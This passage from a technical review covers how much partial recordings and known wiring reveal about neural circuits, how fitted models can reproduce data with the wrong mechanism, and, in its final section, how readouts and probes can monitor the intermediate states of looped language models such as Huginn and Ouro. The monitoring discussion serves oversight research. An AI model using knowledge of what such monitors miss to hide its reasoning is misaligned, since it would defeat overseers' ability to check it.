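
Larger networks can be even more flexible. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose weights are fixed at random and whose biases, the constant inputs to each unit, are trained. It proves that a wide enough recurrent network of this kind can, with high probability, approximate any smooth dynamical system over a finite time. In one experiment, a feedforward network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks using the same random weights and a different set of biases for each task. On most tasks it did about as well as a network with fully trained weights. The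 theorem means that no general method can predict a network's activity from its wiring alone. It doesn't establish that any particular fly circuit is this flexible, because the widths in the proof are enormous and the weights in a brain aren't random.

### Fitting a student to part of a teacher

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how much recordings from a few neurons add when the wiring is already known. They used simulated networks so that they would know the true activity of every neuron. One recurrent network, the teacher, stands in for the brain. A second, the student, has the teacher's connections but not its gains, biases or other single-neuron parameters. They trained the student to match the activity of a subset of the teacher's neurons, then compared the two networks on the remaining neurons.

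They used several teachers, two of which had the wiring of real circuits. One was the circuit that drives the fly larva's muscles, which consists of motor neurons and the premotor neurons that send them input. In *A multilayer circuit architecture for the generation of distinct locomotor behaviors*, Zarin, Mark and colleagues reconstructed 60 motor neurons and 236 premotor neurons in one segment of the larva. The other was the adult fly's head-direction system, which tracks which way the animal is facing.

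A small number of recorded neurons was enough for the student to predict the others well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimension of the network's activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. Without the teacher's wiring, the student failed to predict unrecorded neurons. The longer paper on the same work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, adds that the wiring often doesn't determine the dynamics, even when the network has to perform a specific task, and that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

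The conditions in these tests were favourable, because the student had the exact wiring and had to learn only the unknown parameters. A model of a real fly also has errors in its wiring and in its equations for each neuron, and fitting the gains and biases may not make up for them.

### Why a few recordings can be enough

Suppose the experimenter records voltages of 8, 4, 2 from A in the three-neuron network. The connections onto B are twice as strong as those onto A, so B's voltage must be 16, 8, 4, and C's must be 24, 12, 6. The recording also shows that the voltage halves at each step, so the experimenter can predict the future voltages of all three neurons.

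A student trained on A would make the same predictions, but it might not find the right gains. The first two rows of the table both fit the recording perfectly, as does any other set of gains for which g_A + 2g_B − 3g_C is 0.5. All of these sets predict the same voltages, because the voltages depend on the gains only through that combination. Many models in biology share this property. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* describes models as "sloppy" if their behaviour is sensitive to only a few combinations of their parameters, and suggests that partial observations could reveal those combinations even when most individual parameters remain unknown.

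The same argument applies to more than three neurons. If a thousand neurons all received the same signal s in known proportions, recording one neuron's voltage would still give the voltages of the other 999, even though there would be a thousand unknown gains. The number of recordings needed depends on the activity's dimension, which is the number of independent signals needed to build up every neuron's activity. With two such signals, the experimenter needs at least two recordings.

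If the wiring is unknown, the same recording of A is almost useless for predicting B. A student whose connection strengths are free to vary can match 8, 4, 2 at A while giving B five times A's voltage, or no voltage.

Recording voltages makes prediction easier in this example. If the experimenter recorded outputs instead, A's recording would still show that everything halves at each step, but not the size of B's output, which depends on B's own gain. Most realistic neurons respond nonlinearly, so the size of a neuron's input also affects the shape of its response, and a recording can carry more information about scale than it does here.

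Knowing the wiring only roughly may not be enough either. Therianos simulated the 2,825 most interconnected neurons of the larval brain, with identical settings for every neuron, and compared this network with 1,000 rewired versions. Each neuron kept its number of partners and total outgoing strength, but which neurons it connected to was scrambled. The overall strength of the response barely changed. But when only a few input neurons were active, activity stayed within a fifth of the neurons in the real network and spread to two thirds of those in the rewired versions. Someone who knew only the statistics of the wiring could predict roughly how strongly the brain would respond but would often be wrong about which neurons took part.

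### How the dimension limits the method

Independence from the number of neurons is useful only if the dimension stays low as brains get bigger. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimated the dimension from existing recordings of three animals:

| Animal | Dimensions | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | about 30 | 10% |
| Zebrafish | hundreds | under 0.1% |
| Mouse (extrapolated) | about 10,000 to 1 million | not given |

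These figures are encouraging because a few hundred neurons are a small share of a zebrafish's total. But the estimated dimension rose roughly as a power law with the number of neurons analyzed. If that rise reflects the activity itself, larger brains will need more recorded neurons, although the number needed may grow more slowly than the total.

The dimension also depends on what the animal is doing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* warns that the range of stimuli and behaviour limits how many dimensions an experiment can detect. In Therianos's simulation, the larval network's activity had an effective dimension of about 8.5 with eight independent inputs, but 2,426 with independent input to every neuron. A student fitted while a fly watches one simple pattern may therefore predict the unrecorded neurons well in that experiment but badly in a later one where previously silent signals become active.

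### Which neurons to record

An experimenter who can record only a few neurons should choose ones whose voltages can't be predicted from each other. Suppose the three-neuron network also contains a neuron D, which receives a second signal, u, that is independent of s and doesn't affect A, B or C. After recording A, recording B would add no information, because its voltage is already known. Recording D would reveal u, and s and u together determine the voltage of every neuron that receives a known mixture of them.

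Measurement error also affects which neurons are best to record. If a recording of A is off by 0.3, the prediction for C is off by 0.9, because C's voltage is three times A's. The same error in a recording of C puts the prediction for A off by only 0.1. So if each recording has an error of the same size, C is a better first choice than A, and D should come next.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can guide this kind of choice in full networks by estimating which unrecorded neurons would, if recorded, most improve the predictions for the others. This is an advantage over Liu and colleagues' sensor rule, which doesn't distinguish between the members of a strongly connected component. In the example, A, B and C form one such component, yet C is three times as good a choice as A.

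### A task in place of recordings

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fit their model without recordings. They assumed that the circuit's function was to detect motion, and looked for parameters that would let the known wiring do this.

The model covers 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that processes signals from the eye. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in 721 repeating columns. All neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a scale factor, which is the same for every connection between the same two cell types. The sign of each connection comes from data on which chemicals the cells release and detect. This leaves 734 numbers to learn, whereas a model without the connectome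 would have well over a million.

They then trained the network to estimate how each part of the image was moving in scenes from an animated film. A small decoder converted the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, but the decoder received the activity at only one moment at a time, so the fly network had to make that comparison itself. They trained 50 models from the same wiring and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

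One test was whether the models could predict if each cell type responds more to light getting brighter (ON) or darker (OFF). Experiments had already established this for 32 types. The median prediction of the models was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30. Training contributed little to this accuracy, because models with the correct wiring and random parameters also predicted these preferences accurately. The signs of the connections seem to matter most here.

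Direction selectivity was harder to predict. T4 and T5 cells detect moving edges, and each family has four subtypes, each preferring a different direction of motion. The trained models correctly predicted that T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, and that their input cells don't prefer any direction. Models with random parameters predicted direction selectivity poorly, as did trained models given the connections between cell types but not between individual neurons. The individual connections were enough to predict how selective the cells are, but predicting which direction they prefer also required the synapse counts.

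The choice of task also adds information. Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the same kind of model on various visual tasks in *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* (2024). The model could learn many of the tasks, but only those that involved detecting motion reliably gave accurate predictions of direction selectivity. The method therefore works best when biologists already know what a circuit is for, which they don't for much of the brain.

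### What one measurement adds

Even the right task left some of the activity open. For T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion, the 50 models fell into three groups:

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups differ in task error by less than 0.4%, so task performance is a weak guide to which group is right. A recording of T4c is enough to tell them apart. The models that get T4c's preferred direction wrong also swap the ON and OFF preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4. Lappalainen and colleagues found that keeping only the models that match T4c's measured direction was enough to get both Mi4 and Mi9 right. This is the effect that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar describe, here in a model whose predictions biologists can check against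 a real animal.

Later work confirms that the released models need this kind of help. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 models with the known ones. They agreed in 190 of 400 cases, and in 51 of 80 among the ten models with the lowest recorded task error. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that no single model is correct for all eight subtypes. The 2024 paper's successes mostly come from the collection of models, or the best group within it, and someone who relies on one downloaded model for a neuron's preferred direction has a good chance of being misled.

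### Sparse connections

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method works partly because most pairs of neurons in a brain aren't connected. If a layer of 100 neurons receives input from another 100, there are 1,000 connection strengths to learn when 10% of the possible connections exist, and 8,000 when 80% do. A network with fewer strengths to adjust should have fewer ways to perform the same task.

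They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 25 original networks at each level of sparsity. For each one, they trained a second network on the same task, giving it the original's connections but not their strengths, and measured how closely the responses of corresponding neurons matched. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When the second network also had a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the median was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. Sparsity helps most when the strengths are unknown. The fly model falls between knowing only the connections and having an estimate of every strength, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not the absolute ones.

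These networks have no loops, so the experiment doesn't show how much sparsity helps in a recurrent circuit, where an error in one connection's strength can feed back and grow.

### Missing activity and missing gates

Kratsios and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the whole graph. But their probe receives the output of every gate and predicts labels, whereas the student receives the activity of a few neurons and predicts the activity of the others. Ambiguity in the parameters can prevent correct labelling without harming the student's predictions. For example, if the tape starts as 1, 0, 1, 1, a student version of the three-gate circuit with a NAND at gate a instead of an XOR would predict the activity perfectly but name the gate incorrectly.

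The two methods also use the graph differently. The student runs the network, so each connection has the same effect on its activity as in the teacher, apart from the unknown parameters. The graph convolutional network only mixes the output bits of neighbouring gates. It never computes what an AND or XOR gate would output given its inputs, so it can't rule out an output that contradicts them.

In both lines of work, the number of observations needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the reasons are unrelated. For the circuit, the sample works like an opinion poll and measures the probe's average error, even if the probe's predictions are useless. For the neurons, a few recordings are enough because each neuron's activity combines a few shared signals in proportions known from the wiring. If every neuron carried its own independent signal, a sample could still be used to measure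 average error, but not to predict the unrecorded neurons.

An opinion poll needs a random sample, whereas Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory ranks neurons by how informative they would be to record. An experimenter who records the top-ranked neurons can't use the student's error on them to estimate its error on the rest, because the student trained on them and they aren't typical. To estimate that error, the experimenter also has to record some randomly chosen neurons and leave them out of the training.

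## Accurate predictions from a model with the wrong mechanism

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gave their student network the teacher's wiring. For most recordings from mammalian brains, nobody knows the wiring, so researchers fit the connections too, then study the fitted network in place of the brain to work out, for example, how a circuit holds a memory. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a network can reproduce the recordings almost perfectly and still hold the memory by a different mechanism from the original circuit.

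### Two circuits that add up a signal

An integrator is a circuit that keeps a running total of its input, which an animal might use to accumulate evidence for a decision. Qian and colleagues simulated two integrators with 500 neurons each. On its own, a neuron in either circuit loses 63% of its activity in a time τ (tau), so a longer memory has to come from the connections between neurons.

One circuit is a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity excites itself just strongly enough to cancel its decay, so the network can rest at any level of that pattern. These resting states form a line, and the input moves the network along it. The other circuit is a feedforward chain, in which no pattern excites itself. Each stage passes its signal to the next, and the memory lasts until the signal has left the last stage. Each stage is a pattern spread over many neurons, so the sequence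 isn't obvious in a recording.

The eigenvalues of the weight matrix measure how strongly patterns of activity sustain themselves. A pattern with eigenvalue λ has the time constant τ/|1 − λ|. If λ is complex, the formula uses only its real part. All the chain's eigenvalues are 0, which gives τ, the same time constant as for a single neuron. An eigenvalue of 0.999 would give 1,000τ.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit, or 25 neurons, and fitted a linear model with five internal variables to each recording. They also gave the models the input signal. Both models matched the recorded activity very well. To see which mechanism the models used, they calculated a line attractor score, which Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) had used in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*:

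- score = log₂(longest time constant/second-longest time constant)

A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next one, and researchers have taken anything above 1 as evidence of an approximate line attractor. With Qian and colleagues' settings, the true line attractor scores about 9.6 and the chain scores 0. Both fitted models scored above 6, so their slowest patterns lasted more than 64 times as long as the next ones. Using the fitted models' scores, a researcher would correctly identify the line attractor but would mistake the chain for one too.

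The chain's memory lasts for roughly τ times its number of stages. A model with five variables could contain a chain of only five stages, whose memory would be far too short. The model can match the long memory only with a self-sustaining pattern.

### How a hidden neuron makes another look self-sustaining

To analyse the error mathematically, Qian and colleagues replaced the input signal with random noise to every neuron. The teacher has weight matrix B, and the student is a network of the same type with one neuron for each recorded one. After an unlimited recording, the student's fitted weights are

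- Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

S holds the covariances of the teacher's activity, P keeps only the recorded neurons, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a penalty on large weights. This formula regresses each recorded neuron's input on the activity of all the recorded neurons. If the recording includes every neuron and ρ approaches 0, the student recovers B. Otherwise, the regression attributes input from unrecorded neurons to the recorded neurons that correlate with it.

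Suppose a hidden neuron H excites a recorded neuron X with weight w, and there are no other connections. Set τ to 1 and scale the noise so that an isolated neuron's activity has variance 1. The formula then needs two quantities:

- covariance of H and X = w/2
- variance of X = 1 + w²/2

The fitted weight from X to itself is w times the covariance of X and H, divided by the variance of X, which equals w²/(2 + w²). If w is 2, the fitted weight is 2/3, although X has no connection to itself. When X is highly active, H has usually been active too and is still exciting X, so X's activity falls more slowly than it would without H. The student has no H, so it reproduces the slow decline by making X excite itself, which gives X a time constant of 3 instead of 1.

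*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) proves more generally that a coupling inferred from part of a network combines the true direct effect, averaged over the hidden activity, with a bias that depends on how the hidden neurons correlate with the recorded ones. In the example, the direct effect is 0 and the bias is 2/3. The paper argues that the bias is much smaller in *C. elegans*, where the recordings cover 189 of the worm's 302 neurons.

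The error grows with the number of hidden neurons. If every connection in a chain has weight 1 and the experimenter records only the last neuron, the formula gives:

| Neurons in the chain | Fitted self-weight | Apparent time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 25.2 |

Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for any fixed number of recorded neurons at the end of a chain. As the hidden part gets longer, the student approaches a short chain whose first neuron excites itself with weight 1. It then has one eigenvalue near 1 and the rest near 0, like a line attractor.

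A strong one-way connection has the same effect as a long chain. With w = 10, the self-weight in the two-neuron example is already 0.98. This matters for low-rank networks, which are popular models of the cortex. Their connections carry only a few patterns of activity. If r patterns strongly drive r others without feedback, all the teacher's eigenvalues are 0, but r of the student's approach 1. In simulations that recorded 5% of the neurons for a limited time, a rank-2 teacher produced a false line attractor in the student, and a rank-3 teacher produced a false plane of stable states.

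Symmetric connections don't cause this problem. Suppose H and X excite each other with the same weight w, which must be below 1 for the activity to stay bounded. The fitted self-weight is then w², while the teacher's largest eigenvalue is w. With w = 0.9, the teacher's longest time constant is 10 and the student's is about 5.3, so the student's memory is too short. Qian and colleagues prove that if the teacher is symmetric and the weights aren't penalized, the student's k-th largest eigenvalue can't exceed the teacher's k-th largest. They also show that a symmetric line attractor remains visible in a small sample if its leading eigenvalue is close enough to 1.

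This guarantee is hard to use because a researcher who has to fit the connections doesn't know whether they are symmetric. A fitted self-weight of 2/3 could come from a one-way connection of 2 or from mutual connections of about 0.82.

Sometimes the recording alone is enough to detect the mistake. In the one-way example with w = 2, X's activity has a correlation of 0.15 with its own activity three time units later, but the student predicts 0.37. The students of the 500-neuron circuits showed no such obvious mismatch. Qian and colleagues also tried delay embeddings, which reconstruct a system's state from a series of past measurements, but these didn't appear to distinguish the two integrators either.

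### False cycles and resting states

In a linear network, an eigenvalue above 1 would make activity grow without limit, so a linear student that fits a stable recording can't have one. Real neurons saturate, so a network of them can have such eigenvalues while its activity stays bounded, either settling into another resting state or cycling forever.

Qian and colleagues found both errors in students of nonlinear low-rank teachers. In one case, the teacher's leading eigenvalues had real parts of 0.5, and without noise its activity died away. A student fitted to 10% of the teacher's neurons had a pair of eigenvalues with real parts above 1 and cycled indefinitely. Other students either had stable resting states that the teacher didn't have or lacked some that it did.

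Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, including backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks. All four produced the wrong resting states or cycles, so these errors don't come from one particular method. They also added 200 neurons to a student of a 500-neuron teacher to stand in for the teacher's unrecorded neurons, but the student still overestimated the eigenvalues.

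### Scoring a model on held-out neurons

The usual safeguard in neuroscience is to check whether a model predicts neurons it hasn't seen. This is co-smoothing. The researcher divides the neurons into a held-in group and a held-out group and trains the model on both. On new trials, the model receives only the held-in neurons' activity, infers a hidden state at each moment, and predicts the held-out neurons' firing rates from it. For each held-out neuron,

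- score = (log-likelihood of its spikes under the predicted rates − log-likelihood under its average rate)/(number of spikes × ln 2)

*Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) explains that many models reconstruct the neurons they receive but fail to predict others, and that co-smoothing detects this failure. The co-smoothing score is in bits per spike, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate.

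Co-smoothing doesn't detect every wrong mechanism. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested it with hidden Markov models, which switch randomly between states, each with its own firing probability for every neuron. The teacher model, which generated the data, had four states and almost always moved through them in the same cycle. They trained 400 student models with between 4 and 15 states on this data, using 20 held-in and 50 held-out neurons, and all the students had high co-smoothing scores.

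They then tried to predict the teacher's states from each student's, and each student's from the teacher's. The students with the highest scores contained nearly all the information about the teacher's states. But the reverse prediction worked well for some students and poorly for others, with little relation to the score. A student with ten states mostly stayed in a four-state cycle like the teacher's and rarely used the rest. Another, with eight, had the same cycle plus extra states, some leading into it and others leading out. The extra states produced the same firing as the real ones, so they didn't lower the score.

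Dabholkar and Barak's remedy is few-shot co-smoothing. The researcher freezes the part of the model that infers the hidden states, then uses only k trials to learn how a further group of neurons fires in each state. Extra states make these estimates less precise because each state needs its own. Suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.3 at each of two time steps, and k is 6. A model that assigns both steps to the same state can estimate this probability from 12 observations, with a standard error of 0.13. A model that uses a different state for each step has only six observations per state, so its standard error is 0.19.

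They calculate that the expected loss in log-likelihood is about 1/(2k) for the simpler model and 1/k for the one with extra states. The last step of the derivation seems to be missing a factor of ½, which would make the correct values 1/(4k) and 1/(2k), but the second model still loses twice as much. Among the students whose ordinary scores were close to the best possible, those with higher six-shot scores had fewer extra dynamics.

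They also trained two kinds of large neural network, LFADS and STNDT, on recordings from monkeys performing a maze task. These recordings have no known teacher, so they tested how well each model's hidden states could be predicted from those of the other models, reasoning that extra dynamics are likely to differ between models. With k = 128, the hidden states of models with higher few-shot scores were easier to predict, while ordinary co-smoothing scores were unrelated to how easily they could be predicted. The two LFADS models at opposite extremes had almost identical co-smoothing scores, 0.3647 and 0.3643.

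This is weaker evidence than the experiment with a teacher. It covers one dataset, and k was chosen because it separated the models. If k is too large, the difference between models disappears. At 32 trials or fewer, the LFADS models did worse than simply predicting the average firing rate. Comparing models with one another also can't reveal an error they all share, and Qian and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors are a real possibility.

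### Correct hidden states with the wrong rules

A model may have the wrong rules for how its hidden states change, even if those states contain the right information. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a nerve impulse, in which three hidden variables, n, m and h, control the flow of ions through the cell membrane. They trained models only on simulated currents and voltages. They then fitted a map from each model's internal state and the voltage to n, m and h, and used it to translate the model's dynamics into those variables.

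A model with three internal variables recovered n, m and h with an average R² of 0.995 (1 would be perfect) in the types of experiment it was trained on, but only 0.378 in new types. With six internal variables, the average R² in new types rose to 0.841. In experiments that hold the voltage at chosen levels, the map recovered m with an R² above 0.99, but the translated rate of change of m agreed poorly with the true equations. The voltage alone gave an R² of 0.976 for m, so most of the accuracy in recovering m didn't depend on the model's internal state.

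An error in the estimate of a variable affects its predicted rate of change more when the variable is fast. If the estimate of m is off by 0.01 and m has a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, this contributes 0.1 per millisecond to the error in m's rate of change. Errors in the learned dynamics can add to this contribution or partly cancel it.

### Preferring simpler models

One response is to prefer the simplest model that predicts well. This helps avoid extra states like those in Dabholkar and Barak's student models. Qian and colleagues also point to experiments in monkey motor cortex, where models with unrestricted weights predicted the response to stimulation poorly, while low-rank models captured how quickly activity recovered.

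But in the integrator experiment the simple model, a line attractor with one slow variable, is wrong, and the true mechanism is a chain with hundreds of stages. Researchers commonly choose the smallest number of internal variables that explains enough of the variance, and Qian and colleagues found that this would select at most two for these circuits. Few-shot co-smoothing probably wouldn't help either, since it penalises unnecessary states and the false line attractor has very few.

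*Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* requires different hidden states to produce different neural activity. A five-variable model of the chain that meets this requirement still lacks hundreds of the chain's stages.

### Perturbing the circuit

A direct test is to change the activity and see whether the circuit responds as the model predicts. In the two-neuron example with w = 2, suppose the experimenter gives X a brief extra pulse. After three time units, 5% of the pulse remains in the real circuit, but the student predicts 37%.

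Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did a test of this kind in mice. Nair and colleagues had earlier inferred a line attractor in the hypothalamus from a fitted model and linked it to the intensity of aggression. The new experiment used light to activate five neurons at a time, chosen because they contributed most to one of the model's variables. As the model had predicted, repeated pulses to neurons chosen for the slow variable raised activity in steps until it levelled off after the third pulse, and activity stayed raised during the 20 seconds between pulses. Pulses to neurons chosen for a faster variable changed activity only briefly before it returned close to its earlier level, also as predicted.

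This is good evidence that the hypothalamus generates the slow activity itself rather than just passing on a slow signal from elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against a feedforward chain inside the hypothalamus, because a chain can also add up pulses. However, Vinograd and colleagues found that neurons contributing to the attractor tended to excite one another, and that line attractors were more stable in mice where this excitation was stronger. Both findings favour recurrent connections. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the stimulation to tell the two mechanisms apart.

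*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) examines what experimenters can learn by combining interventions with recordings of different groups of neurons. Under its assumptions, they can recover the hidden state up to a change of coordinates, and the coordinates agree across recordings. This requires that the neurons in each group, and those shared by any two groups, be enough to determine the whole hidden state at a given moment. In the chain of 500 stages, 25 neurons aren't enough to determine the whole hidden state.

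### Adding biological constraints

In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared generic recurrent networks with networks that follow some known rules of cortical wiring. They simulated two circuits, each with two 250-neuron areas, A and B. B had connections back to A in only one circuit, but the two circuits' normal activity was almost identical. They fitted both kinds of network to this activity and then, without retraining, tested them by activating or silencing B.

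| Average distance from the true activity | Generic network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trials, no feedback from B | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Perturbed trials, no feedback from B | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Normal trials, with feedback | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Perturbed trials, with feedback | 1.22 | 0.28 |

The generic networks were slightly better than the constrained ones on normal trials but far worse on perturbed trials. When Sourmpis and colleagues silenced B, A became active on every trial in the generic networks, although the true effect was small or zero. Averaged over all the perturbations, the generic networks mispredicted the change in how often A became active by 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks. The recordings included all 500 neurons, so hidden neurons can't explain the failure. Normal activity alone didn't contain enough information to determine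 the connections.

Two constraints accounted for most of the improvement. Each neuron could excite or inhibit its targets, but not both, and inhibitory neurons could connect only within their own area. These rules matter for this test because the experimenter silences an area by activating its inhibitory neurons. If a model has a false inhibitory connection from area B to area A, activating B's inhibitory neurons also directly suppresses A. Making the neurons fire in realistic spikes added little to the improvement.

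The advantage was smaller in real mice. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted 1,500 neurons from six areas of the cortex and predicted the effect of silencing each area on how often the mice licked for a reward. The average error was 21 percentage points for the generic networks and 16 for the constrained ones. The constrained networks underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas.

More detailed information about the wiring can help more. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units. With no restrictions on the wiring, the best program beat standard forecasting methods on the kinds of visual motion used in training, but it failed on a new kind, and its effective connections didn't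 match those in the simulated circuit. When Lueckmann and colleagues specified which connections existed, but not their strengths, the search found a program whose connections had the correct signs and nearly correct strengths. That program also predicted the responses to the new motion and to brief artificial pulses.

They also showed that the correct mechanism can predict badly. When they ran the true circuit without its visual input, its activity decayed to rest. Its predictions were then worse than those of a baseline that predicted average activity, so anyone choosing between the two by prediction error alone would have rejected the true circuit.

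## Reading intermediate states of looped language models

Every state of a looped language model with public weights is available, so the task is to work out what the states mean. A neuroscientist, by contrast, has to infer the activity of neurons that the electrodes missed.

### How a looped model produces a token

Huginn, a research model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, has eight layers and loops the middle four. It predicts the next token as follows:

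- Two input layers convert each token of the text so far into a list of 5,280 numbers, e.
- A second list of the same length, the state s, starts out random.
- In each round, the model combines s with e and runs the result through the four middle layers. Their output is the new s.
- After the last round, two output layers and a final weight matrix W convert s into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

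If F stands for one round and C for the output layers, then

- sᵢ = F(sᵢ₋₁, e)
- next-token probabilities after r rounds = softmax(W · C(sᵣ))

The layers also use attention, so the state at one token depends on the states at earlier tokens. Huginn's developers drew the number of rounds at random during training, with an average of 32. Raschka explains that whoever runs the model can choose another number, such as 8 or 64. With 32 rounds, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

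Ouro, from ByteDance, loops all its layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Both apply them four times, for a total of 96 and 192 layer applications. Ouro's state starts as the token's embedding, and the model doesn't supply the text again in later rounds. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls this a carry loop, because after the start the prompt exists only in the state that the model carries forward. It calls Huginn's design a re-read loop.

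Looping reduces the number of weights a model has to store, but each application of a layer takes as much computation as it would in a standard transformer. Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, which held computation per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens roughly equal. The estimated saving in training was 6.8% to 18%.

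### What OpenAI has said about Astra

The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses loops. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the article had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their remarks come close to an official confirmation that Astra uses loops.

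Raschka quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki doesn't mention loops in this statement. Depth here means the number of operations that must happen one after another, so the statement limits the total number of layer applications and not the number of rounds. For example, 120 layer applications could come from 120 separate layers, from 60 layers applied twice, or from 10 input layers, 20 layers applied five times and 10 output layers. OpenAI hadn't published the number of rounds when Raschka wrote.

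A looped model can still write out its reasoning before it answers, since the loop only adds computation between one written token and the next. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's site, the company's chief scientist says that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring written reasoning. Looping is not among his reasons, which include that models can now do much more without writing out any reasoning. He sees promise in training monitors with direct access to the network's internals, and the states between rounds would be an obvious input for such a monitor.

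### Readouts and probes

A researcher can read a state with a readout, which applies the model's own output layers to the state to see which token the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The other way is to train a probe on states with known labels.

Intermediate states are awkward to read in a standard transformer because each one goes to the next layer, and the output layers never receive it during training. Researchers can still apply the output matrix to these states, a method known as the logit lens, but the matrix was not trained on them. In a looped model, every round ends at the same layer, and the last round's state goes from there to the output layers. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of rounds, so its output layers can read states from many different rounds. Ouro has an exit gate, a small trained component that can select the output of an earlier round.

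For these reasons, Olszowiec and colleagues consider readouts of looped models exact. This claim holds only at the end of a round, and it is safest within the range of rounds used in training. Reading a state partway through a round, such as after layer 20 of Ouro's 48 layers, presents the same difficulty as reading an intermediate state of a standard transformer.

A readout also reduces thousands of numbers to a prediction of one token. If a model is computing a sum that will appear 50 tokens later, the readout may show only that the next word is "the". A researcher can train a probe to detect the sum itself, or anything else they have labels for, but the model may not use what the probe detects.

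### When the next token settles

Olszowiec and colleagues took readouts after every round in eight looped models from four families, using maths problems, arithmetic, harmful and harmless requests, and questions about short passages. For each token in the models' answers, they found the earliest round whose most likely token stayed the same in every later round. If the most likely token after each of four rounds is 7, 8, 7 and 7, the prediction settles in round 3, even though 7 was also the most likely token after round 1.

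| Model | Input, looped and output layers | Layer applications before the first readout | Answer tokens settled in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, four versions | 0, 24 or 48, 0 | 24 or 48 | 76–89% |
| Parcae | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 76–89% |
| Rec-OLMo | 4, 6, 4 | 14 | 76–89% |
| LoopUS | 2, 25, 1 | 28 | 33% |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 33% |

The range of 76% to 89% covers the six models in the first three rows. LoopUS reached 96% in round 2, while Huginn needed 8 to 11 rounds to reach 90%.

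Olszowiec and colleagues describe Huginn as the only model whose predictions settle gradually. Much of that difference may come from how many layers each model applies per round. Huginn's first readout comes after only eight layer applications, and its eighth to eleventh come after 36 to 48. The larger Ouro has already applied 48 layers by its first readout, so Huginn doesn't settle late when measured in layers. LoopUS doesn't fit this explanation, since only a third of its tokens have settled by the end of round 1, after 28 layers. Its gate smooths the change from one round to the next, which may limit the first round's effect.

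The results also depend on how many rounds each model ran. The Ouro models ran for six rounds although they were trained with four, so a change in round 5 or 6 counts against them. Huginn ran for 16 rounds, half the average in its training, and some of its tokens might have changed if it had run longer.

In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the probabilities came after the most likely token was final, and that token's lead over the runner-up kept growing. The most likely token changed about as often on hard maths problems as on easy ones. The difference between the easiest and hardest of five levels was less than 0.08 changes per token in every model. In arithmetic, however, Huginn changed its prediction more often when the numbers were longer, from 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

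### Small changes with large effects

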